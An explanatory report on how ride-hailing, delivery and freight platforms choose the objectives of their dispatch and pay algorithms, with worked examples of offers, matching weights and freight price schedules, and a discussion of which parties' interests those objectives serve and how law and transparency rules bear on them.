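# Whose objectives should platform matching algorithms optimize when they set worker pay?

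## How platforms assign jobs and set pay, and whose interests are at stake

Ride-hailing (Uber, Lyft), food delivery (DoorDash) and part of road freight run on platforms, companies whose apps connect customers with drivers, couriers or truckers and set the terms of each job. For every job, the platform's software decides which worker gets the offer, a choice called dispatch, and how much the offer pays. It makes both decisions by maximizing or minimizing a quantity, called the objective, such as customers' average wait or the profit on a trip. The platform chooses the objective, but the results also affect workers, customers, restaurants and shippers, who often want different things.

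### From request to payout

The customer sees a price first. For UberX, Uber's standard service, the price is the sum of a base fare, charges for time and distance, any tolls, and a surge charge when demand is high.

In its early years, Uber's dispatch system immediately matched each rider with the closest available driver. It now waits a few seconds, collects nearby riders and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates the gain with two riders. Under the old rule, one waits 2 minutes and the other 9. Under batching, each waits 4 minutes, so the total wait falls from 11 minutes to 8, but the first rider waits twice as long. Location matters most in the match, with driving time counting more than distance. Vehicle type and special cases such as airport queues also count.

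The chosen driver then gets an offer. Uber used to pay a fixed rate per mile and minute, but in many cities it has moved to dynamic pay, called Upfront Fares, which an algorithm sets for each job. According to Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained*, the amount depends on the trip, past data about areas and times of day, and current demand, including how soon the driver is likely to get another trip. Uber (2022) gives the example of a higher fare for the request with the longest pickup in an area. The formula is not public. Uber's spokesman did not answer The Markup's questions about how the algorithm calculates driver fares, according to *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), in which Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch objected that the secrecy makes verification impossible.

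Everything on Uber's list concerns the trip, the place or the hour, but pay could also depend on the worker. With personalized pay, a platform pays workers different amounts for the same job because of data about each of them. Someone who sees only one driver's offers cannot distinguish personalized pay from ordinary dynamic pay.

Before accepting or refusing a job, the driver sees the pay, the destination, and the time and distance of both legs. A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which she will accept a given job. If the platform offers less, she refuses and it has to find someone else. Refusing can also limit what a driver sees about later jobs. In May 2021, Uber began showing full trip details in California only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, with cancellations counting as refusals (Uber, *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, 2021).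 Uber said it made the change because pickup times had increased by 56%.

After the trip, the driver and the platform split the customer's payment, and the platform's share is called the take rate. In the same Uber post's example of the older rules, a rider paid $19.10 for a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco, of which Uber kept 25% ($4.78) and the driver got $14.33, with some rounding. In April 2021 Uber left the driver's rates alone but redefined its fee as whatever the rider pays minus what the driver earns. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that in London, since early 2023, prices and pay have varied independently of each other. The take rate there now changes from trip to trip and, by the paper's measurements, has typically risen. Drivers cannot see in the app what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking. Since December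 2024 the app has shown them a weekly average.

Delivery adds a restaurant to the parties involved and makes tips a regular part of the worker's income. DoorDash's base pay runs from $2 to more than $10 per offer, depending on estimated time, distance and "desirability". DoorDash's *How Is Your Dasher Paid?* explains that offers pay more when couriers tend to find them undesirable. Tips are added to base pay and do not change it. Couriers can also choose to be paid by the hour for the time they spend on deliveries. DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays* adds that couriers with Platinum status get priority access to high-paying orders, so dispatch affects earnings even where the pay formula is the same for everyone.

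In freight, a shipper has goods to move and a carrier, which may be a single trucker, moves them. A broker agrees on a separate price with each. A digital freight platform can take the broker's place. Its margin is the difference between the two prices, so once the shipper's price is fixed, each dollar cut from the carrier's rate adds a dollar to the platform's margin.

### Paid time and waiting time

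Pay per job is a poor guide to a driver's hourly earnings, because she spends part of the hour waiting. Uber (2018) split a driver's hour into idle time, time en route to a pickup, and time on a trip. The last two make up engaged time, which runs from accepting a job to finishing it. Utilization is engaged time as a share of all logged-in time.

The distinction matters most for a pay floor, a legal minimum for platform work that can apply per job, per engaged hour or per logged-in hour. California's Proposition 22, a ballot measure that voters approved in 2020, uses engaged hours. As Uber described the formula in 2021, a driver's earnings over two weeks must total at least 1.2 times the local minimum wage for each engaged hour, plus 30 cents a mile. If the minimum wage is $15, the floor is $18 per engaged hour. A driver who is engaged for 60% of their logged-in time is then guaranteed only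 $10.80 per logged-in hour, before adding the mileage payment and subtracting the cost of running a car.

A platform that pays only for engaged time also has a reason to want idle drivers. As Binns and colleagues point out, it can make rides easier to get by having more drivers wait for work, without raising its costs.

### What each party wants

Workers want good hourly earnings after expenses, and they want to know roughly what they will earn. The audit that Binns and colleagues developed with drivers and a workers' organization measured hourly pay, Uber's share of the fare, waiting time, and how predictable the work was. Many workers also value choosing their own hours.

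Customers want a low price, a short wait and a car that comes. This can conflict with what drivers want, as it did in California, where Uber let drivers set their own multiplier on the fare for about a year. Uber withdrew the feature in April 2021. In the post announcing the withdrawal, it reported that over the preceding months, 80% of riders who were matched with a driver whose multiplier was above the standard rate had declined the ride and not requested another. The post does not separate the effect of a slightly higher price from that of a much higher one.

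The platform wants profit and growth, which require keeping both workers and customers on the app. In slides from 2018, Uber called it "incredibly hard" to balance the utilization of drivers' hours against customer satisfaction while growing. A restaurant wants to pay a small commission and have the courier arrive when the food is ready. A shipper wants the load collected on time at a rate it can budget for. The public also has a stake, although it takes no part in the transaction. It shares the roads with cars circling for work, and it may have to support workers whose earnings fall short.

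Some of these wishes are compatible. For example, a shorter drive to the pickup benefits the rider, the driver and the platform. But the driver and the platform have conflicting interests in how the customer's payment is divided, since at a given price every extra dollar for the driver comes out of the platform's margin.

### One trip, two possible offers

A hypothetical trip illustrates the conflict. A customer pays $20 for a ride she values at $24, and the ride costs the driver $8 in fuel, wear and time. The platform can offer $10, which the driver accepts with probability 0.6, or $14, which the driver accepts with probability 0.9. Drivers sometimes refuse offers above their costs because they hope for a better one or don't want to go that way. If the driver refuses, the trip doesn't happen and nobody gains or loses.

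The driver's surplus from a trip is the pay minus the driver's cost, and the customer's surplus is the trip's value to the customer minus the price. Multiplying each surplus by the chance that the trip happens gives that party's expected surplus from the offer.

| | Offer of $10 | Offer of $14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the trip happens | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Platform's margin | 0.6 × (20 − 10) = $6.00 | 0.9 × (20 − 14) = $5.40 |
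| Driver's surplus | 0.6 × (10 − 8) = $1.20 | 0.9 × (14 − 8) = $5.40 |
| Customer's surplus | 0.6 × (24 − 20) = $2.40 | 0.9 × (24 − 20) = $3.60 |
| Total surplus | $9.60 | $14.40 |

An algorithm offers the driver $10 if its objective is the platform's profit on this trip, and $14 if its objective is any of the other rows (completed trips, the driver's surplus, the customer's surplus or the total). The lower offer earns the platform an extra 60 cents but reduces the combined surplus of the driver and the customer by $5.40. Even if every driver accepted $14, the platform would make $6.00, the same as it makes at $10.

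The example leaves out two opposing effects. A real platform passes a refused request to another driver, so a refusal more often means a delay than a lost trip, which makes low offers look even more profitable. But customers who wait too long and drivers who tire of poor offers eventually leave, so a platform that counted its profit over years might choose $14 out of self-interest. Which effect is larger will depend on the market, especially on how easily customers and drivers can go elsewhere.

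Like changing the objective, adding a constraint can change which offer the algorithm chooses. A constraint is a condition the algorithm must satisfy whatever its objective. If at least 80% of requests must end in a trip, or if this job has a pay floor of $12, only the $14 offer of the two qualifies. The algorithm still maximizes profit, but it has fewer offers to choose from.

### Aligned with whom?

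The software that picks $10 works as intended, since it delivers the profit on the trip that its operator asked for. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups and on society. The $10 offer does well on direct alignment but badly on social alignment. More robust engineering can repair a failure of direct alignment, but Korinek and Balwit argue that social failures typically come from a conflict between individual and group goals and therefore require governance. Multi-stakeholder alignment means making an automated system serve several groups whose interests conflict, not only its operator.

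LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar position using the economics of delegation, in which a "principal" gives a task to an "agent" who may not act in her interest. A system can have the wrong objective, its principals can lack the information to check on it, or it can serve some principals at the expense of others. The third failure is possible even when the system performs almost perfectly and transparently, and it is the only one in the one-trip example. Real platforms also have the second, since a driver offered $10 cannot tell whether the customer is paying $12 or $20.

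A platform could reply that the driver was never its principal. She is the other party to a bargain and can refuse a bad offer, and buyers everywhere try to pay less. LaCroix avoids this reply by counting the people a system affects among its principals, but that comes close to assuming the conclusion. The reply seems stronger as a defense of how the money is split than as a defense of the lost trips. People will disagree about how two consenting parties should divide $20, which is a matter of bargaining power and fairness. But for every ten requests, the $10 offer also loses three trips that the $14 offer would have saved, each worth $16 more than it costs to provide. Customers bear part of that loss, and they have no say in what the platform offers the driver.

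Even a platform that accepted all this would have to weigh one group's interests against another's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes human disagreement about how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and turns instead to procedures that people accept, such as voting. That leaves open who should get a vote on a platform's objective.

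### Why legal status matters

Whether the driver in the example has any guaranteed minimum pay depends largely on her legal status. An independent contractor is in business for herself and generally has no right to a minimum wage, while an employee has the full range of protections. UK law has a category in between, the "worker", with rights to the minimum wage and paid leave. In *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Uber drivers are workers. The first of its five reasons was that Uber sets the fare and therefore dictates what drivers earn. The court also upheld a finding that working time includes all the time a driver is logged in, within her licensed area, and willing to take trips, but according to Binns and colleagues, Uber still pays only from the drive to the pickup onward. In California, Lyft agreed in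 October 2026 to pay $272.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified drivers as contractors between April 2016 and December 2020, according to Maxwell's *Lyft Agrees to $272.5 Million Settlement In California Driver Misclassification Lawsuit* (2026). If the court approves the settlement, about 87% of the money would go to drivers. Lyft maintains that it classified them correctly, and it need not reclassify anyone now, because Proposition 22 lets platforms treat drivers as contractors. A similar case against Uber was still pending.

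The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) presumes employment when the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts already running, the presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026. The relevant facts include the use of automated systems to organize the work, and the directive's definition of those systems covers the pricing of individual assignments. Setting pay by algorithm may therefore count as evidence that a platform is an employer.

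## What dispatch algorithms maximize when they choose a worker for a job

Dispatch affects a driver's income even if every trip pays the same. Suppose each trip pays $12 and lasts 15 minutes. A driver who spends 5 minutes between trips, waiting for an offer and driving to the pickup, completes three trips an hour and earns $36. A driver who spends 15 minutes between trips completes two and earns $24. Real trips also differ in price, length and destination, so a driver's income also depends on which trips the algorithm assigns them.

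### Batch matching as an assignment problem

Like Uber, Lyft and the large Chinese ride-hailing platform DiDi match riders and drivers in batches. For each batch, the software solves an assignment problem. Each possible pair of a job i and a worker j gets a number w(i,j), the weight, which represents how good the match would be. The variable x(i,j) equals 1 if job i goes to worker j, and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the x(i,j) so as to

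maximize Σ w(i,j) x(i,j) over all pairs,

subject to Σᵢ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every worker j, and Σⱼ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every job i.

The constraints limit each worker to at most one job and each job to at most one worker. Standard methods solve the problem exactly, so the platform's choices are the weights and the filters that exclude some pairs beforehand. Most improvements to Lyft's matching over the years changed the weights or the filters, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023).

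Take two drivers and two riders, with these pickup times in minutes:

| | Rider A | Rider B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Driver 2 | 3 | 10 |

A nearest-first rule that handles rider A first sends driver 1. That leaves driver 2 for rider B, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Batching sends driver 1 to B and driver 2 to A, for a total of 6. To write this as a maximization, let each weight be 20 minus the pickup time. The nearest-first matches then score 18 + 10 = 28 and the batched ones 17 + 17 = 34. (The 20 matters. If the weight were just minus the pickup time, the best possible score would be zero, from serving nobody.)

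Batching halves the total, but driver 1 gets a 3-minute pickup instead of a 2-minute one. That extra minute may matter much less than the fares. If rider A is going a mile for $8 and rider B is going to the airport for $30, batching also moves the $30 trip from driver 2 to driver 1. If the fares were reversed, batching would make the same matches and driver 1 would lose the $30 trip. These gains and losses may even out over hundreds of trips, but the formula doesn't ensure this unless the platform adds a term for fairness.

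### Distance, price and the chance of a completed trip

DiDi at first broadcast each order to every available driver within a set radius, and the first to accept got it. When it began matching orders and drivers in batches, it weighted each possible match by pickup distance. Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* why DiDi didn't use price instead, even though a company might want to maximize fares or drivers' total income. When orders outnumber drivers, an algorithm that maximizes price serves the most expensive orders first, which can mean long pickups, and repeatedly leaves people who want short trips without a driver.

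A weight can also reflect the chance that a match will lead to a completed trip. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiDi's dispatcher that predicts for each pair whether the driver will accept, whether either side will cancel afterward, and whether the trip will be completed. The dispatcher combines these predictions into a weight and solves the assignment, all in a 2-second cycle. In a simplified example, a $20 trip has an expected fare of $12 if it is offered to a driver who accepts with probability 0.6, and $18 if it is offered to one who accepts with probability 0.9, so the second driver may get the offer even if they are farther away.

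Before assigning a job, the platform can also hold back a poor match for some seconds in case a better one turns up. In *EXHOLD*, Liu, Wan and Lu (2026) describe such a system, which DiDi runs in Brazil. In training, a completed trip scores +1 and a cancellation scores a penalty, which is larger if the passenger cancels than if the driver does. They say this is because passengers' bad experiences are harder to predict from past data. The system also limits how often it may delay a match that would have ended in a completed trip. A limit of 1% worked best in simulation.

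### The value of where a trip ends

A driver who drops someone in a quiet suburb late in the evening may earn nothing for the next half hour, and a weight based on pickup distance doesn't account for this. Reinforcement learning, which trains software on the rewards that follow its actions, can include it. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes DiDi's first system of this kind. According to Qin and colleagues, the software divides the city into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes. For each hexagon and slot, it uses past data, such as a month's worth, to estimate how much a driver there can expect to earn over the rest of the day. This estimate is called the value function, V.

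DiDi computed V offline and updated its policy every few days or weeks. Lyft began work on its own system in early 2020, when the pandemic was making historical patterns unreliable, and launched it everywhere in late 2021. It updates V continuously as requests come in. The weight of a match at Lyft is

w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the immediate reward from the trip, p is the chance of a cancellation, V(s) is the value of the driver's present place and time, and V(s′) is the value of the destination on arrival. The factor γ, a number below 1, discounts later earnings according to the trip's duration d.

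Suppose that, ignoring cancellations and discounting, a driver's current position is worth $60 in expected earnings over the next few hours. A $20 trip to a suburb worth $30 has a weight of 20 + 30 − 60 = −10, so the algorithm leaves her free for a better trip. A $14 trip to a district worth $65 has a weight of 14 + 65 − 60 = 19. If the estimates are right, she'll earn more by the evening with the $14 trip. But these values describe an average driver. A driver who plans to go home after this trip gets no benefit from a busy destination, so she would prefer the $20 trip.

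Subtracting V(s) also affects which driver gets a given trip. If one candidate is in a place worth $60 and another in a place worth $30, the weight is $30 higher for the second, who gives up less by leaving. Qin and colleagues say this promotes fairness when free drivers outnumber orders. That seems right, but the fairness is only between places. In the hexagon version, two drivers in the same hexagon at the same time have the same V, even if one has earned $200 that day and the other $50.

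DiDi and Lyft both describe the aim as maximizing drivers' long-term earnings. DiDi paid drivers a predetermined percentage of the price, so maximizing fares also maximized pay. The Lyft paper describes r, a term in its dispatch formula, as the driver's earnings in one place and the trip fare in another. The difference matters when a platform sets price and pay separately, as Uber does in London. Suppose one trip is priced at $30 and pays the driver $15, while another is priced at $25 and pays $18. If everything else is equal, the first trip has the higher weight when r is the fare, and the second when r is the pay. A platform could switch definitions without changing the rest of the formula, and drivers would have no direct way to tell.

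Uber has added a value function to the metric that ranks its matches, and uses it in more than 400 cities. The model also learns from drivers' idle time, which counts as zero reward, so it gives a lower value to trips that end where drivers tend to sit idle. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports that the company retrains the model weekly and relies on it less for matching when its predictions get worse.

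### Whether drivers earned more

To test a dispatch algorithm, a platform alternates it with the old one across the whole city and compares the periods, a design known as a switchback experiment. Applying the new algorithm to only half the drivers would distort the comparison, because both halves compete for the same riders. In its earlier tests, DiDi switched algorithms every three hours and reversed the order every other day. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so a proper comparison needed periods of more than four hours. The Brazilian test of holding ran for 21 days in five cities, from December 2025 to January 2026, and switched every 30 minutes.

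| System | Reported change for riders and the platform | Reported change in driver earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiDi's later value function, a neural network (Qin and colleagues) | Shares of orders assigned and completed up 0.5–2% | Up 0.5–2% |
| Lyft's value function (Azagirre and colleagues) | 13% fewer requests without a driver, 3% fewer rider cancellations, over $30 million more revenue a year | No figure |
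| Uber's value function (Uber) | 2.2% fewer rider cancellations | Up 0.52% |
| DiDi's holding of poor matches (Liu and colleagues) | Completion up 0.49%, passenger cancellations down about 2% | Up 0.50% |
| DiDi's driver and passenger profiles (Lyu and colleagues) | Completion up 0.33%, total fares up 0.47% | No figure |

Lyft's case is odd because its algorithm is supposed to maximize driver earnings. The paper says that the change created higher earnings opportunities for drivers, and Kellogg Insight (2023), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports an increase in drivers' earnings "corresponding" to the extra revenue. Sébastien Martin, one of the paper's authors, attributes the improvement to better use of drivers' time. This explanation is plausible, because the same drivers served more riders, but it doesn't show how much more a driver made per hour. *GenMatch*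 (2026), which covers a newer DiDi system for international markets, lists four test measures: the share of requests answered, the share completed, pickup time, and total fares. Driver earnings are again missing, although total fares would be a fair substitute wherever drivers still get a fixed percentage of them.

The measured gains are real but small. For a driver who takes in $200 a day, 0.5% is a dollar. The gains are also aggregates, so some drivers may have lost money. And a test that switches between algorithms every few hours can't show whether better earnings later attract more drivers, who then share the work.

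Bad dispatch can reduce drivers' income by more than these improvements raise it. In one variant of the Brazilian test, the software held only the worst-rated matches, for a fixed 30 seconds. This changed only the timing of matches, but driver income fell by 3.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tried different penalties for cancellations, which is close to a direct experiment on whose interests the objective should count. The version that penalized drivers' cancellations more heavily reduced them by 1.06%, against 0.92% for the version DiDi adopted, which favors passengers. But driver income rose by 0.43% under the first version and 0.50% under DiDi's. Equal penalties raised it by 0.18%. The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons, and the gap between 0.43% and 0.50% could easily be noise. It is plausible, though, because drivers also lose a trip when a passenger cancels, so an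 objective that appears to favor drivers won't necessarily raise their income more.

### Food delivery

At Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, a courier may carry as many as five orders at once during the noon peak, so the rule of one job per worker no longer holds, and the score of a bundle is not the sum of its orders' scores. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns a whole city's orders every 30 seconds. The system first works out the route each candidate courier would take with the new order added. It then scores each pairing of courier and order on measures such as how late the order would arrive and how much farther the courier would travel, and looks for the assignment with the best total. The weights on these measures change over the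 day because weights that suit a quiet afternoon don't work at lunchtime.

Liang and colleagues describe the courier's interest as enough orders for a decent wage, in safe and stable conditions. Their headline results since 2019 are a 20.96% shorter average delivery time, 23.77% less courier travel per order, and savings of about $230 million a year. These results don't include courier pay. Less travel per order lets a courier complete more orders in an hour, but she earns more only if more orders are available and the pay per order doesn't fall enough to cancel the gain. Meituan has since improved its predictions of the routes couriers choose. *MRGRP* (2025) reports that the new predictions cut the average error in estimated arrival times by about 15%, which helps customers directly and perhaps helps couriers indirectly.

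In one engineering post, DoorDash described a similar mix, with an objective that combines delivery speed and courier efficiency. In another, it said its models estimate how an order will unfold if a particular courier gets the offer. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) connects assignment with pay. One of the main things DoorDash can adjust in assignment is the batch rate, the percentage of deliveries that share a trip with another delivery. DoorDash also offers peak pay, a bonus that brings out more couriers at busy times. The two can partly replace each other, since fewer couriers can handle the same number of orders if each carries more. A higher batch rate could therefore reduce the bonuses DoorDash needs to pay, even with the same base pay formula.

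### What is public, and who sees the good jobs

The companies have published the general form of the problem, the kinds of data they use, and average results from tests they chose to report. They have mostly not published the numbers that determine the trade-offs. Liu and colleagues give the order of the penalties but not their sizes in the main account of the method. Uber explains how it trains the value function but not what else is in the ranking metric or how much each part counts. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the platform's own margin on a trip affects which worker gets it.

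The treatment of drivers who refuse or cancel jobs is somewhat better documented. In the city where Lyu and colleagues ran their test, DiDi sorted drivers into 32 groups by past behavior, including cancellations, and a language model wrote a profile of each group for the prediction system to use. The paper acknowledges that if a profile says a group tends to cancel orders with long pickups, the system may stop giving its members those orders, which could reduce their earnings. It argues that any accurate prediction model would do the same, and that written profiles at least let the platform's staff check for bias. Drivers who dislike long pickups may welcome the change, but a driver whose habits differ from her group's may not, and the paper does not propose showing her the profile.

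Loyalty tiers make the preference explicit. DoorDash, for example, gives Platinum couriers priority on high-paying orders. A platform could do this by adding a bonus to the weights of favored workers or by offering them the best orders first, and DoorDash doesn't seem to have published which method it uses. Either method mostly redistributes pay among couriers. If two couriers are equally close to a $14 order and a $6 order, the one with higher status gets the $14 order and the other gets the $6 order, but their combined pay is $20 with or without the priority.

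When status depends on the acceptance rate, it also gives workers a reason to accept offers they would otherwise refuse. Suppose that one more refusal would make a courier lose her status, and that losing it would cost her $25 in good orders over the following week. She would then do better to accept an order that pays up to $25 less than the lowest amount she would normally take. The platform gets the unpopular order delivered without raising the pay for it. Uber justified its acceptance rule in California by pointing to longer pickup times, and refusals do make customers wait. But a platform can also deal with refusals by paying more for the orders workers avoid, so that the platform or the customer bears the cost instead of the worker.

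## How a freight platform searches for the lowest price a carrier will accept

Freight brokers routinely raise the price of a job that nobody takes, because they have already promised the shipper a truck. Uber Freight, a broker Uber launched in 2017, has published how its software sets the timing and size of these increases. Platforms rarely state so plainly what their pay algorithms optimize. Uber Freight's software minimizes the expected cost of getting each load moved, most of which is the carrier's pay.

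### One load and a deadline

*Freight Pricing with a Controlled Markov Decision Process* (De Roo, 2021) describes the original method. Once Uber Freight accepts a load from a shipper, it has until the pickup time to find a carrier. This lead time averages four to five days but can be as short as three hours. The software posts a price and can change it as the pickup approaches. If no carrier books the load, Uber Freight's staff either look for a truck themselves or move the pickup to a later day. Both cost extra, and the software also accounts for the damage a postponed pickup does to the relationship with the shipper.

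A Markov decision process, a standard model for problems like this, describes a series of decisions in which the chances of each outcome depend only on the current situation and decision. Here the situation is the time left and the state of the market, the decision is the price, and the outcome is either a booking or another hour of waiting.

Let V(t) be the expected cost of moving a load that is still unbooked t hours before pickup, and let q(p) be the chance that a carrier books it within the hour at price p. Then

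V(t) = min over p of [q(p) p + (1 − q(p)) V(t − 1)].

The platform pays p with probability q(p). Otherwise an hour passes and the expected cost becomes V(t − 1). The software starts from V(0), the cost of the cheaper fallback, and works backward. A later post by Chong, Ro and colleagues, *Reimagining Uber Freight’s carrier pricing algorithm to drive better outcomes*, has the same equation, with q(p) written as Pr(Bₜ | pₜ, Sₜ), where Bₜ is a booking and Sₜ is everything besides the price that affects the chance of one.

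Suppose that booking a truck manually costs $1,200 in all, and that the chance of a carrier accepting an offer rises in a straight line from 0 at $600 to 1 at $1,200. If carriers refuse the last offer, the platform must book manually for $1,200. An offer of p therefore saves 1,200 − p with probability (p − 600)/600. The expected saving is largest halfway between $600 and $1,200, so the software offers $900, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 1,200 = $1,050. An hour earlier, a refusal has an expected cost of only $1,050, because the platform can still make the $900 offer. The best offer is then halfway between $600 and $1,050, or $825, and the expected cost is 0.375 × 825 + 0.625 × 1,050, or about $966.

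| Offers left | Expected cost after a refusal | Best price now | Chance of a booking | Expected cost now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,200 | $900 | 50% | $1,050 |
| 2 | $1,050 | $825 | 37.5% | $966 |
| 3 | $966 | $783 | 30% | $910 |
| 10 | $767 | $683 | 14% | $755 |

The price starts low and climbs, and the platform expects to pay less when it has more time. The example exaggerates this effect by assuming that a new group of carriers looks at the load every hour. In practice, a carrier who sees the load at one o'clock may have already refused it at noon, and carriers who know that prices climb have a reason to wait. The single-load equation also omits the competition between loads for the same trucks and the limit on how many loads Uber Freight's staff can book by hand.

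Uber Freight estimates q(p) from past bookings and from bids, in which carriers name their own price. De Roo values bids because they show what might have happened if only the price had been different. When the estimate of how low the market price is remains uncertain, the software assumes a cheaper fallback than its best estimate, which lowers its offers and tests whether anyone will accept them. A separate controller adjusts prices when loads book faster or slower than planned. Uber Freight tells carriers that prices may fall if loads are booking faster than normal, so carriers who accept quickly can lower the price of the next loads.

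The company also tells carriers that the price in the app is the same for everyone, which means that posted offers, at least, aren't fitted to one carrier's data, so a carrier who would have hauled the load for $650 still gets the posted $825.

### Why Uber Freight replaced the method

Chong and colleagues report two weaknesses. First, errors in the estimated booking chances build up over a hundred or more hourly steps. The software picks the price with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one whose cost it has underestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. As a result, prices were too low, especially long before pickup.

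In the example, suppose the software estimates that a refusal of the first of two offers will cost the platform $950, when the true figure is $1,050. It then offers the carrier $775 instead of $825. This $50 cut raises the platform's true expected cost by only about $4, from $966 to $970. But over many hours such mistakes compound, and too many loads are still unbooked when trucks get expensive.

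The second weakness was that adding live information, such as activity in the app, multiplies the number of situations the software has to evaluate, so the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

The new method looks only a limited number of hours ahead. If a load is still unbooked after that, the method uses a predicted cost, a weighted average of what similar loads cost in the past. It can leave out past loads that were booked with more time to spare than the current load has left, since the current load can no longer be booked that early. It measures similarity with many decision trees, which sort loads by features such as location, pickup time and market conditions. Two loads are more similar when more of the trees put them in the same group.

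Uber Freight first tried the predicted costs in its secondary booking channels and then compared the new method with the old one in a switchback experiment. The total cost of covering loads fell by a statistically significant amount, with no harm to the secondary measures. The post doesn't give the size of the reduction. It attributes the reduction to smoother prices, which led carriers to book earlier, before costs climb sharply in the last 24 hours.

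Carriers probably both gained and lost. Correcting the underestimates should raise early offers, and truckers who book earlier can plan their week better. But fewer loads now reach the last day, when prices are highest. Carriers earned less per load on average, unless most of the savings came from staff time. Chong and colleagues expect the savings to allow lower prices for shippers and attract more loads, which could also help carriers, but they give no figures on carriers' income.

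### What the objective leaves out

Uber Freight's pricing software treats the carrier's pay as a cost to minimize, whereas DiDi and Lyft treat a driver's fares or earnings as a reward to maximize when they dispatch. The carrier's fuel, empty miles, working hours and safety affect Uber Freight's price only if they change the chance that someone books the load.

Suppose two carriers would both accept $825. One is 10 miles from the pickup and would spend $500 on the whole job. The other is 150 miles away and would spend $750. The platform pays $825 either way, so its objective gives it no reason to prefer the first carrier, even though she would make a profit of $325 and he would make $75 after driving 140 more empty miles. Uber Freight does pay separately for some later problems, such as long waits at a warehouse or empty miles when a shipper cancels at the last minute.

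Some carriers accept loads that lose money, so q(p) does not fully account for their costs. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, summarized comments from carriers in the Federal Register (2024), and some of them reported hauling brokered loads at a loss because they needed revenue to service their debts. Even when most carriers accept a price, it may therefore be too low for them to maintain their trucks. Some carriers also blamed low rates for stress and unsafe driving. These complaints come from an interested party and lack systematic data, but the mechanism is plausible.

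Accident risk has recently become a cost for brokers as well. On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court opened them to lawsuits over accidents involving the carriers they hire, and Abbott (2026) tells carriers to prepare for tougher vetting in *Impact of SCOTUS ruling on broker liability*. According to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026), injury suits under state law can now go to trial. A broker that includes expected damages in a load's cost would rather pay a safe carrier $850 than a riskier one $825 if the riskier carrier adds more than $25 in expected damages. If the broker posts one price for everyone, it is simpler to bar risky carriers from booking. Fewer carriers would then compete for each load, which should raise the price paid to the rest.

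### The price the carrier doesn't see

The shipper's price doesn't appear in the equation either. Suppose the shipper in the example pays $1,150 and the platform has time for two offers. If a carrier books at $825, the platform's margin is $325, or 28% of the shipper's payment. If a carrier books at $900, the margin is $250, or 22%. If nobody books and the platform has to spend $1,200, it loses $50. The average margin, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is $184, or 16%.

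That is close to the real averages in a January 2024 study cited by the regulator, which found average broker margins of about 13.5% to 15.4%, depending on the type of truck. Brokers told the regulator that margins on single loads vary because they often fix the shipper's price for a year but buy trucking load by load, sometimes at a loss. A trucker who hauled the $825 load and then saw the shipper's price might feel cheated by the 28% margin, although part of it covers the platform's running costs and its losses on other loads.

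US carriers have had a right to see that price since 1980. According to J. J. Keller's *Records to be kept by brokers*, the regulation, 49 CFR 371.3, requires a broker to record what it received for its services, who paid, and what freight charges it collected. The broker must keep the record for three years, and each party to the transaction has the right to review it. In 1949, federal regulators considered capping brokers' commissions but lacked the data to set a cap, so they required brokers to publish their maximum charges. In 1980, they replaced that requirement with the right to inspect the records.

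In practice, few carriers see these records. Many brokers' contracts make carriers waive the right to inspect them. Other brokers allow inspection only at their main office, or they stall. One carrier complained that a broker had said it could take ten years to respond, since the regulation sets no deadline. *Broker Transparency* (Lindic and Jaroslawski, 2026) mentions that a dispute over a waiver, involving a $1,500 load of ice cream, has also put the broker TQL in court.

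The records also matter for waiting time and deductions, not just the basic rate. One commenter described a broker that charged the shipper $50 an hour for a truck's waiting time after the first hour, but paid the carrier $35 an hour and only after the fourth. For a six-hour wait, the shipper would pay $250 and the carrier would get $70. Carriers also complain about chargebacks, which are deductions for alleged damage or delay. They can't check these without knowing whether the shipper withheld the money.

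### The proposed transparency rule

In May 2020, two groups representing small truckers petitioned the regulator for stronger rules. Both wanted a ban on waivers, and one of them, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), also wanted brokers to send the record automatically within 48 hours of a completed job. The Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA), which represents brokers, asked the regulator to abolish the right to review. The regulator rejected TIA's petition in March 2023 and granted the truckers' petitions, but didn't promise to adopt everything they requested.

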